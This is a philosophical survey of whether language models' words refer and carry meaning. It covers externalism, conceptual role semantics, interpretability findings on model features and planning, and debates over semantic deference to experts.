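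Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) gives another argument against the idea that history fixes reference. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because H₂O figures in the word's history and XYZ does not. Ostertag accepts this explanation for that contrast. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one has to cite a difference between them. For example, if John has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and José and Maryan do not, it helps to learn that only John had untreated syphilis. But the word's history contains no such difference to explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since wherever there was water there was also oxygen, all the way back to the first use of the word.

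Chemists use "water" for more than pure samples of H₂O. They ask for a glass of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory the mixture of isotopes that counts as water depends on the experiment. An appeal to experts would therefore work only if ordinary speakers deferred to exactly the right subset of chemists' uses, and Ostertag sees no way for history alone to determine that subset.

Ostertag argues only against the view that history alone makes a model's words refer. He accepts that they could in principle refer if models can intend to refer, or if reference does not require deference. The oxygen problem also arises for human speech. English speakers somehow attached "water" to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients, and a newcomer to the language might inherit that reference without having to establish it again. Ostertag leaves open whether inheriting it takes an intention.

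### What researchers have found inside models

The second premise rests partly on a description of how models work, which researchers can check. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word but then computes internal states that vary with the surrounding text. The claim about "bat" is therefore true only of the first step.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested whether these states affect a model's predictions. They used three models of very different sizes and pairs of sentences containing the same spelling in two senses. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's state for the word in one sentence with its state from the other, then looked at the ten tokens the model ranked as most likely to come next. For words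 with unrelated meanings, the overlap with the predictions for the other sentence was only 23–34% after a swap in the early layers, 66–79% in the middle layers and at least 95% in the late layers. The late figure is unsurprising, since little computation remains after the swap. The exact numbers also call for some caution, because one of the example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the state for "bank" cannot reflect the later words that distinguish the two senses. Still, the objection about Muhammad assumes one fixed vector per name, and current models don't work that way.

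The description of a model as a store of token sequences has less support. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then features that favoured "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks much like the way Sita works out train directions from memory, though a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active in the model.

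In one of their examples, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia became active although the word wasn't in the prompt. The model's two most likely answers, visual disturbances and protein in the urine, are both signs of preeclampsia, so even a random choice between them would have been about that condition. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In another test, many of the same features were active when the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, which would be surprising if it tracked only strings of characters.

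Models sometimes also prepare for a word well before they produce it. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku often had features active for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", and these affected the wording that led up to it. When the researchers planted a different last word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and later work suggests the ability varies between models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes models that begin the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme about halfway through. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear signs of planning at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested, but not in the smaller ones. Planning over shorter distances seems more common. *What's the plan?* (2026)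 reports evidence that all 23 of its models chose the article before a noun to suit the answer that was coming.

There is also some evidence that models represent other people's intentions. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell from the internal states of six models whether the sender of a message wanted something recognised or evaluated, although three of the models did not act on this information by default.

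None of this shows that models have intentions. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and planning a rhyme is not the same as wanting to tell somebody something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a modest standard, in which a thought about bats leads to a sentence about bats. An internal state that accompanies talk of Texas and leads to "Austin" meets at least the causal half of that standard. A sceptic can still deny that the state is a thought about Texas, since the model formed it from text alone. That may be right, but the objection then depends on the claim that text cannot give an internal state its subject matter, which externalists dispute, and no longer on the claim that models only look up the next token.

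### Children and slips of the tongue

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton objects that requiring communicative intentions would exclude much ordinary human speech. On the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" doesn't have this set of intentions, yet she is plainly using language. A person who says "Nice to see you" also need not be trying to make anyone believe anything.

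These examples count against using Grice's account to decide who can use language. They count less strongly against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who introduced implicit attitudes so that children would qualify. A child has some concept of what she wants, and her wanting it explains why she uses the word. But the less the sceptics require of children, the more their argument depends on showing that models fail to meet even that requirement, and part of their evidence is the mistaken claim about vectors.

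Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, grant that chatbots lack communicative intentions but dispute the first premise. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue produces "Rats belong to the family felidae." She has said something false about rats and loses the point, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", having meant the message for his own child. If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. It would be strange to tell her that the message had no meaning.

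Stone and Stojnić think that the word a speaker has used depends on an unconscious process of selection. Several words in her mental store become active at once, and the most active one is selected, even if it is the wrong one. Something comparable can happen in a model, because training separates its states for "racket" in contexts with words like "tennis" and "serve" from those in contexts with "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić can therefore agree that Sita said something false about the window, since she selected the word for the animal, but they don't think an intention had to do the selecting.

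Slips are a serious problem for the first premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant at least meant to say something, and that a slip gets its meaning from a practice in which people mostly say what they intend. That is plausible, but it moves the intentions needed for meaning from the individual speaker to the practice, and a model's training text comes from the same practice. The sceptics have a stronger case with rare uses of words. If a forum has its own use for a common word, training may never have formed a separate state for it, and then nothing inside the model selects the forum's use over the ordinary one.

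### Who connects the word to the experts

If chatbot output is meaningless, it is odd that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by returning to the example of the ants. If Sita came across an ant trail in the sand that read "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically understand it as though a competent English speaker had written it. If asked how the trail got there, she would readily agree that it meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader supplies through this sort of pretence "ersatz meaning".

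On the sceptics' view, a reader can benefit from pretending that a chatbot's words have meaning. Suppose she asks whether any mammals can fly, and the output is "A bat is a mammal and can fly." She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the sentence would be irrelevant and obviously false if it were about sports equipment. The sceptics hold that nothing about the output makes her reading correct, and that she adopts it because it is the one most likely to teach her something. They accept that she can gain knowledge this way, although not by testimony, since nobody has told her anything.

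Proponents of this view resist the comparison with a photocopier. They argue that a copier preserves a text that an author wrote with certain intentions, whereas a model responds only to statistics. To show this, they imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the two languages were the same, a model trained on that community's writing would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English. An externalist can accept all of this, because Putnam's Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth also matched internally, yet their words stood for different liquids.

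On the sceptical view, the user gives the model's words their meaning, whereas externalists think the words' history has already done so. Someone who asks a model about the bootstrap means the word as statisticians use it, and reads the answer in that sense. Because she defers to statisticians, the answer can be right or wrong. Leighton likewise observes that when a person has a model draft an email, communicative intentions are plainly present, though not necessarily in the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also focuses on the receiver, and treats whether models understand as a secondary question.

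The user can only interpret a word this way if she knows which community's word it is. The reader of the sentence about bats knew enough to rule out sports equipment. A newcomer to statistics doesn't know enough to do the same, so picking the most favourable reading could mislead her. If the model gets the bootstrap wrong, she might suppose that it is describing another method with the same name and miss a plain mistake. It is safer for her to decide first which community's usage she wants and then judge the answer by it. That is much easier if the answer says which field the term comes from and who introduced it.

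## The view that meaning lies in the relations between words

According to one long-standing theory, a word's meaning consists mostly of its relations to other words. A language model certainly learns a great deal about those relations. It is open to dispute whether a model also has the right connection to a word's history, where externalists look for meaning, or to a speaker's intentions, where sceptics look for it.

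Conceptual role semantics holds that a word's meaning consists in its conceptual role, which is the part it plays in reasoning, or the inferences that lead to it and from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "brother". Someone who understands the word is prepared to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

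Much jargon seems to work this way. Ned Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. They cannot learn the terms one at a time from definitions in everyday words, because no such definitions exist.

The theory also explains why contact with the world is not enough for having a concept. The philosopher Robert Brandom, explaining an idea from Wilfrid Sellars, contrasts a person who reports that it is cold with a parrot or a thermostat that only responds to cold. Only the person has the concept, because only she knows what implies that something is cold and what its being cold implies. A thermostat has the contact with temperature that a text-trained model lacks, but it draws no conclusions from that contact.

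### Postage stamps and an octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill applied the theory to language models in response to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had imagined an octopus eavesdropping on a conversation between two people on land. The octopus learns to use the word "coconut" as they do, but it could not pick out a coconut from other objects. Bender and Koller concluded that skill at predicting words could never give a model meanings.

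Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit", which have no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to particular objects than it seems. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Very roughly, a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered, so the word's meaning depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with one.

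A model that has learned how stamps, letters and delivery go together has part of this role. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach it because people's concepts shaped the text in the first place, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced them. Whether a given model has succeeded is, in their view, an empirical question, which researchers have to settle by examining how its internal states relate to one another. They already saw a partial yes in 2022, citing for example a model that had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour from text alone. They do not dismiss reference, but treat it as one optional part of a word's role. (Researchers were divided at the time. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions, about half of those working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text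 could understand language in a non-trivial sense.)

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against the theory using logical words, where it is most convincing. According to the theory, to mean "and" by a word is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". They grant that models conform to these rules. But so does an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both inputs are on, and its on and off states could just as well represent lights being bright or dim. The pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B are statements that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that models don't produce such statements.

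Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with other symbols, such as those for true and false. A single gate has very few of these relations, whereas a model's "and" is connected to an entire vocabulary, a difference the comparison leaves out. Each additional relation rules out some alternative readings, though relations alone probably could not rule out all of them.

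*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human conceptual roles are themselves grounded in bodily experience and shared norms, so a model that copies only the relations captures little of the meaning. This is plausible for "headache" but less so for the statistical term "bootstrap", since a statistician's understanding of the method depends little on anything she has seen or touched. The norms matter more, but statisticians apply them largely in writing, by accepting some claims about the method and rejecting others.

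### Five sentences about medicines

The simplest way to get from text to relations between words is to count. Suppose a model's entire training text consists of these invented sentences:

1. Paracetamol eased her headache and brought down her fever.
2. He takes paracetamol for a headache.
3. Acetaminophen is good for a headache or a fever.
4. An antibiotic kills the bacteria behind an infection.
5. The antibiotic cleared up his infection, and the fever went too.

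The table gives the number of sentences in which each medicine appears together with each of four other words.

| | headache | fever | infection | bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| acetaminophen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| antibiotic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity of "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" is (2×1 + 1×1) / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95. For "paracetamol" and "antibiotic" it is 1 / (√5 × √6), or about 0.18. The first two words are the British and American names of one drug, and their counts give them similar vectors even though they never occur in the same sentence.

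But similarity captures much less than conceptual role. If the text also said that ibuprofen is good for a headache or a fever, "ibuprofen" would score 0.95 with "paracetamol" too, although it is a different drug. Someone who knew only these counts would be like Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, but many inferences work in only one. If a drug is penicillin, it is an antibiotic, but an antibiotic need not be penicillin. And the sentence "Antibiotics do nothing for a headache" would raise the similarity between "antibiotic" and "headache", just as "Antibiotics cured my headache" would.

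Current models do much better than this because they take account of word order and the rest of the passage. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen argue in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) that these models are still distributional at their core, since they start from a vector that reflects which words a word tends to appear with.

### An internalist reply to the causal chain

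Defenders of conceptual role can accept that words also refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, go further and reject the causal account that Mandelkern and Linzen offer. They think it works at best for a narrow class of expressions, mainly names and terms for natural kinds. Words like "democracy" and "love" have histories, but those histories do not lead back to an object that somebody once named. It is also unclear what place "here" would pick out in a model's output.

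On this view, people, rather than words, refer to things. Two people can communicate without a shared language that connects their words to things, because the languages in their heads overlap enough. When Luke texts that Peano proved incompleteness, his readers use their own internal models of the world to judge the message false.

Even so, Baggio and Murphy think that models lack the cognitive systems that give human words most of their meaning. But they also see a problem with calling the output meaningless, because people need to be able to check it. If "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing when a model produced it, the sentence could be false only under some reader's interpretation. They therefore separate reference from aboutness. A model's summary of physics papers can then be about electrons, and make true or false statements about them, without the model referring to electrons.

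Defenders of this view are persuasive about "democracy", but less so about "arthritis". They object that the notion of a speech community is too vague for a science of language. That may be true, but without some such notion it is hard to explain why Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction.

### Which combinations are possible

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate by their answers to four yes-or-no questions. One is whether a model's words have inferential meaning, which lies in the relations between pieces of text. The other three concern reference, which might come from an internal structure that matches the structure of the world, or from outside causes such as the history of the training text. Some philosophers, including Patrick Butlin, hold that outside causes suffice only for chatbots that have learned from human feedback.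 The questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, or twelve if outside causes cannot suffice both for all models and for chatbots only. Søgaard found defenders for only five and added a sixth.

| Inferential meaning | Reference through matching structure | Reference through outside causes | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | Bender and Koller |
| yes | no | no | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
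| yes | yes | no | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| yes | no | yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| yes | no | chatbots only | Butlin |
| yes | yes | yes | Søgaard |

(Baggio and Murphy sit a little awkwardly in their row, given how little they think models have in place of human concepts.)

Søgaard thinks the view in the top row is hard to defend. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, yet they draw sensible inferences from sentences they have never seen. He suspects that people who call models "all syntax" mean only that models lack reference.

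In favour of matching structure, he points out that researchers can line up the word vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without giving the system any translations. This connects words only with other words, but similar methods connect words with representations of images and with recordings of brain activity. He calls this weak reference, because it reaches representations of the world rather than the world itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that two models can have similar internal geometry without responding to the same property of their input.

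He rejects Butlin's position because chatbot training might leave all of a model's parameters unchanged. On that position, the model would then refer, while an identical copy from before the training would not. He also objects that relying on history alone is too permissive. Two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it connects doors with slamming and the other because it connects them with Benny. They would have the same history, but the first seems to understand the sentence better. Even a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would have the right history.

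He allows both sources of reference. He suggests that internal structure naturally fixes what colour words refer to, and that chains of communication fix what names refer to. If so, looking for one row that fits a whole model may be a mistake.

### Same sentences, different things

Suppose two offices each have a printer named Gerald, and people in both write things like "Gerald has jammed again". A model trained on either office's messages would learn the same relations between words, but the name refers to a different printer in each office. Putnam's Twin Earth raises the same problem for "water". More text would not distinguish the two meanings as long as both communities write the same things.

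In Burge's example, by contrast, the difference between the two societies would show up in what they write. In the second society, where "arthritis" also covers the ailment in the patient's thigh, doctors would write about arthritis in thighs and dictionaries would give a wider definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of conceptual role can accept Burge's conclusion by holding that the community, rather than the individual, fixes a word's role. So where a profession has itself decided what a word covers, a model has a good chance of learning this from the profession's writing.

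### When most people get the word wrong

The community's writing may also contain many mistakes. If three people post that they took an antibiotic for a headache, the count for "antibiotic" and "headache" in the example rises from 0 to 3, and the similarity between "antibiotic" and "paracetamol" rises from 0.18 to 0.81. The effect is large because "antibiotic" was rare. With a thousand times as many correct uses of the word, the same three posts would leave the similarity at 0.18.

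Grindrod and colleagues found a similar pattern when they built two small language models and tracked how they changed as the training text grew. They were examining an old objection to theories of this kind, that if each word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, any change could alter every meaning. They argue that a change matters for communication only if it alters the distances between words relative to one another. A word's resistance to such change was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people used it. Most jargon is rare in general text, so a few careless writers can distort its meaning more than they could a common word's.

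Word vectors also depend on whose writing they are built from. According to *SECNLP* (2019), a survey of word vectors in medicine, vectors built from health forums better capture how the public uses medical terms, while those built from research papers better capture professional use. *Domain-Specific Word Embeddings with Structure Prediction* (2022) found that the nearest neighbour of "power" was "generators" in natural science and engineering, but "powerful" and "control" were nearest in the social sciences and humanities. One set of vectors trained without regard to field showed no clear tendency either way. Unlike these older methods, current models can often identify the relevant sense from the conversation. But identifying the topic as medicine does not settle whether to follow professional or public usage.

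Block notes that people make errors when they reason with a word, so a theorist who identifies meaning with conceptual role has to say which connections count as correct. Some philosophers answer that meaning lies in the inferences people ought to make, rather than those they do make. When a community fixes a term's meaning, it is natural to add that the community's experts settle which inferences people ought to make.

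Experts write their definitions in words, so a model can learn them from text. A pharmacologist may write in a textbook that an antibiotic kills bacteria or stops them growing, and elsewhere that paracetamol does neither. A model that has learned both can infer that paracetamol is not an antibiotic, however many forum posts mention the two together. Experts can also put some tests for telling things apart into words. A botanist can write that elm leaves are lopsided at the base, and a model can pass this on to someone standing under the tree. But the definition doesn't give the model a reason to trust it over a hundred posts that disagree. To decide which to trust, the model has to take into account who wrote what, which is not part of the word's conceptual role.

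### Role and reference together

Many philosophers who explain meaning by conceptual role accept that this role is only part of a word's meaning. On what Block calls the two-factor view, a word's meaning has an internal part, its role in reasoning, and an external part, what it refers to. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in the internal part, while "water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth differ only in the external part.

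The medicine example shows why both parts are useful. Someone who does not know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug could take a full dose of each. Her mistake makes sense only if the two words play different roles in her thinking, and it is dangerous only because they refer to the same drug. The two Geralds are the reverse case, since the name plays one role but refers to two different printers.

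Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask what ties a sentence's role to its truth conditions. Why couldn't a sentence have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that everyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they think of them as two parts of meaning. For community-fixed terms, at least part of an answer is that the same people's practice gives the word both its history and its accepted inferences. But a model may inherit a word's history from a handful of texts that taught it almost nothing about the word's role.

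### Where relations between words are enough

Named techniques suit this view best. The paper that introduced the bootstrap defines the method in words, and many of its properties follow from that definition, such as that one observation can appear twice in the same new sample. A model that reliably draws such consequences has most of what a statistician needs from the word. The same is true of terms that a profession has defined in writing, such as "arthritis", if the model gives the profession's texts enough weight. For words like "gold", whose correct use depends on facts about nature, a model can learn every accepted test and still share any mistakes experts have not yet discovered.

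Names are the worst case for this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Kripke, points out that a person doesn't have to be ready to make any particular inference to use "Aristotle" correctly. A name works more like a label, so when a group gives something an old name as an in-joke, the name has little role to learn beyond what the group happens to say about it.

Slang falls somewhere in between and raises a complication that the encyclopedia discusses for insults. "Boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans, and on one account its role is to let people infer "x is cruel" from "x is German". Most people reject that inference but still understand the word. It seems that to understand a group's word, one must know which inferences the group makes with it but need not make them oneself. A model could learn those inferences for slang from text, if the text includes enough of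 the group's own conversation.

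## Whether deferring is a matter of meaning or of knowledge

When Burge's patient gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, he defers to his doctor. This may be what philosophers call semantic deference, where he lets doctors settle what his word "arthritis" stands for. Or it may be epistemic deference, where he is already talking about arthritis and accepts what the doctor says about where it can occur because she knows more about it.

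Roughly, according to Cappelen and Deutsch, someone who defers semantically wants her word to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use it, while someone who defers epistemically gives high credence to what the experts tell her about the thing. A person can do one without the other. For example, botanists count bananas, but not strawberries, as berries. A cook can believe everything botanists say about how the plants grow and still call strawberries berries in the kitchen.

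Advice that a language model should defer to experts could refer to semantic or epistemic deference. If non-experts' words get their meaning from semantic deference, a model that does not defer to experts on "arthritis" may not be talking about arthritis at all. If only epistemic deference matters, the model is talking about arthritis but is badly informed.

### The received view

Many philosophers think that people who cannot say exactly what a term covers still mean the same thing by it as experts do, because they defer to those experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, what people are thinking about depends partly on expert opinion, because they assume that others know better which things belong to a kind.

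Everyday mistakes make this plausible. In *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, Thuns (2020) imagines a man who tends to confuse the words "courgette" and "cucumber". He says there are courgettes in the fridge, when it holds only cucumbers. He bought the cucumbers, put them there, and has them in mind when he speaks. What he says is still false, and he would admit it if someone corrected him.

François Recanati gave the view a more exact form. A student hears from a teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches (figures of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as in "all hands on deck"), and repeats it knowing only that a synecdoche is some figure of speech. If the word stood for whatever the student understands by it, the sentence would be true as long as Cicero used enough figures of speech of any kind. Recanati therefore proposes an operator, Rₓ(σ), that takes a public word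 σ and a person x who understands it, and gives the student a concept. That concept picks out its content by the rule "whatever x means by σ", much as "I" picks out whoever is speaking. The student and the expert then have the same content in mind but reach it by different rules.

Recanati adds that the chain must end with somebody who uses the word without deferring. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield imagines a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". Nobody, not even the guru, understands the word, so the members can't give it a meaning by deferring to one another.

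Woodfield also found a problem with Recanati's account of the student. Suppose the teacher wrongly uses "synecdoche" for all metonymy, which is naming a thing by something connected with it, as when "the Crown" stands for the monarchy. By Recanati's rule, the student has said that Cicero's prose is full of metonymies. A linguist then tells him that very few of Cicero's figures of speech are synecdoches, and he accepts this. If he now defers to the linguist, the rule implies that she never contradicted him, and that he changed what he means by the word without changing his mind. Thuns avoids this result by separating semantic from epistemic deference. The student defers semantically throughout to experts in rhetoric as a body, but epistemically to his teacher and later to the linguist.

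Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye defend a version of deference that needs no experts. A speaker who picks up a concept recognises that other people already use it, and wants to use the same concept with the same reference. They concede that this makes deference sound too intellectual. Their view resembles Kripke's requirement that someone who receives a name intend to keep its reference.

### What Putnam and Burge required

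Cappelen and Deutsch reject all these versions and argue that the received view rests on a misreading of its founders. The word "deference" appears in neither Putnam's paper nor Burge's. Putnam did say that people who cannot recognise gold can rely on a special group of speakers who can. But that may mean only that they have to ask someone else whether a ring is gold. It does not follow that they must defer to those speakers in order to mean gold by "gold".

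The two societies in Burge's argument differ in how people use the word. Cappelen and Deutsch construct a parallel case that uses a name and doesn't involve experts. Max knows little about a man called Alfred except that he is the doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had received the name and ended up with the job, Max's own history could have been the same, but he would have been talking about the twin when he used the name.

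One detail in Burge's paper supports this reading. He remarks that the patient could have dropped dead just as he told the doctor his fear. The argument works just as well for that patient, who never accepts a correction. But he might still have been ready to accept one, and Jackman points out in *Individualism and Interpretation* that Burge stresses the individual's "intentions or attitudes toward communal conventions" in the same paper. Burge may well have thought that these attitudes matter, even though he did not call them "deference".

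An externalist might want such a requirement because it supplies something inside the speaker's head that ties her word to other people's. Cappelen and Deutsch consider it a leftover from internalism. In *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2016) likewise describe it as a way for theorists sympathetic to internalism to accommodate social facts without changing their core commitments. They offer an explanation based on causal and historical relations instead. Theorists who identify meaning with use have a similar motive, since they need to explain how someone who uses a word oddly can share its ordinary meaning. In *Deference and the Use Theory*, Devitt (2011) objects that appealing to deference is inconsistent with their theory.

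### Who counts as an expert

Suppose that ordinary speakers do have to defer to experts on arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch consider three groups who might be those experts, and find a problem with each:

- Experts on the disease. Many of them speak only Mandarin and have never come across the word "arthritis". A patient should believe what they say about joints, but it is hard to see how they could settle the meaning of an English word.
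- Experts on the word. A linguist may know its etymology and pronunciation while being as confused about the disease as anyone else. Nobody proposes that patients should defer to linguists.
- Experts on both, such as an ordinary English-speaking doctor. But a world authority on the disease whose first language is Mandarin might have a gap in her English, and think the word also covers complaints outside the joints. Even native speakers could use the word carelessly if they normally used a Latin term instead.

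To exclude the careless doctors, a defender would have to define the experts as those who use "arthritis" correctly. But then something other than the experts must determine which uses are correct.

This circle is a serious problem if individual experts are supposed to fix the meaning, but less serious if a profession does. Doctors as a body could settle what "arthritis" covers through their textbooks and usual practice, although any one of them can get it wrong. Thuns describes groups like this, in which several scientists working on a disease each rely on the others for different parts of it, so perhaps nobody uses the word without deferring at all. That explains how the community's word gets its meaning, but it does not show that a patient must defer to the profession to use the word with that meaning.

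A whole profession can also be wrong. People once thought that whales were fish and that fire was an element. If "whale" had meant whatever the experts of the time understood by it, finding out that whales are mammals would have changed the word's meaning. Most people would say instead that it was a discovery about whales. Thuns argues that we could keep Recanati's idea of a chain ending in someone who fully understands the word only by letting people defer to ideal future experts, and concludes that this is too great a concession.

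De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, accept deference to future experts for words like "water", but as stand-ins for the nature of the substance itself. They say that experts on water track and study the substance, and that what these experts know about it does not define the word. But if people turn to the experts for their knowledge, it is hard to see what is left of semantic deference to them. "Arthritis" is different because doctors partly decide what counts as arthritis.

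### Speakers who do not defer

Kripke argued against description theories using cases in which speakers refer to someone despite being ignorant or wrong about that person. Cappelen and Deutsch use the same method to argue against deference.

Some people want to defer to the experts on arthritis but believe that the experts are religious gurus. They do not defer to the real experts, yet they are still talking about arthritis when they complain of it. Other people are confused about what deferring is, and think it is enough to say "yes" to whatever an expert says. Some words, such as "tall", have no experts, yet everyone can use them. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed and killed them all, people would still have been able to use the word "quotation".

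Another case is the rebel, who understands what experts and deference are but refuses to defer because she thinks experts are part of a repressive system. This case is especially persuasive because rebels often want to contradict the experts. If she says that arthritis can spread to the muscles and her doctor denies it, they disagree only if they are both talking about arthritis. If refusing to defer gave her word a new meaning, nobody could reject medical opinion without changing the subject.

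Alfred the Anarchist is a counterexample to Kripke's requirement, and to Sainsbury and Tye's. He asks his neighbour about the noise at night, and the neighbour explains that their newborn, Alpha, often wakes up. Alfred has read Kripke and trained himself never to intend to use a name the way the person he heard it from uses it. He still says things like "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much." Cappelen and Deutsch think he is plainly talking about the baby.

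The man who called his aardvark Napoleon intended to give the name to something new, and Alfred has no such intention. Perhaps an intention like that can change what a name refers to, but it does not follow that everybody else needs an intention to keep the reference the same.

Wanting to follow someone's usage may not be enough either. Suppose Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max wants his own word "dog" to mean whatever Bob means by it. According to Cappelen and Deutsch, when Max says "I own a dog", he still hasn't said that he owns a cat.

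### Deference as openness to correction

A natural reply is that these examples show only that people have odd opinions about deference, and that such people may still defer. De Brabanter and Leclercq treat deferring as a usually unconscious disposition that can differ from word to word. For Thuns, deferring means being ready to accept correction. Even a linguist who has mastered "synecdoche" has this disposition if new work in rhetoric could lead her to revise her understanding of it.

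According to Jackman, the disposition shows in how Burge's patient responds when his doctor contradicts him. The patient could keep his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh by deciding that he and the doctor mean different things by "arthritis", but he gives up the belief instead. He doesn't have to put into words an intention to follow common usage.

This reply handles several of the counterexamples. Someone confused about what deference is may still accept corrections like anybody else. For words without experts, such as "game", De Brabanter and Leclercq say that people defer to the usage of the whole community. They add that people rely on a dictionary or a parent because they think the dictionary or parent follows the right source. A guru's followers could be doing the same, since they presumably trust him to know about the condition that everybody calls arthritis.

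The reply has more trouble with people who refuse correction, which they can do in two ways. A patient who hears that arthritis cannot occur in the thigh might say "The doctors are wrong about arthritis." He would then be using the word in its usual sense to express a false belief. Or he might say "Well, that's what I call it." He would then resemble Jackman's example of someone who insists on calling stools "chairs", knows that this is not standard, and explains his usage to anyone who might misunderstand. It would be perverse to accuse that person of a false belief about chairs, because he means something different by the word.

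Alfred does neither of these things. Cappelen and Deutsch expect a defender to say that Alfred's behaviour is deferential whatever he claims, and they answer that Alfred will avoid any behaviour the defender names. They can stipulate this because they invented him, though one may wonder whether anyone could live that way. But Alfred does not need to avoid all such behaviour. As long as nobody corrects him and he does not announce a private use, he is just a man who picked up a name and uses it. It seems best to say that a word keeps the meaning it had when the speaker learned it unless the speaker gives it another. On this view, being ready to accept correction is normal and is good evidence of whose word someone is using, but it does not give the word its meaning.

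Semantic deference still has a smaller role, because people belong to several communities at once. Jackman notes that the patient's talking to a doctor matters. When he grumbles to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. People also tolerate a loose use of "bug" more readily than one of "insect". In cases like these, a speaker's attitude may help determine which standard applies to her words.

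### Keeping knowledge in other people's heads

Even if people do not have to defer, relying on experts for half-understood words has obvious advantages. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* begins with Ned, who says that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. Narcolepsy is a sleep disorder, so most people would say that Ned has a false belief about it. This raises the question of how he can be thinking about narcolepsy when nothing he knows would let him identify it.

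A common answer is that Ned's word means "whatever the experts around here mean by 'narcolepsy'". O'Madagain has several objections. Ned may insist that he was thinking about a disease, not a word. A small child can believe that the stove runs on gas without having any notion of meaning or reference. And to reject the same thought that Ned accepts, the doctor would have to think of narcolepsy as whatever she herself means by "narcolepsy", which is absurd.

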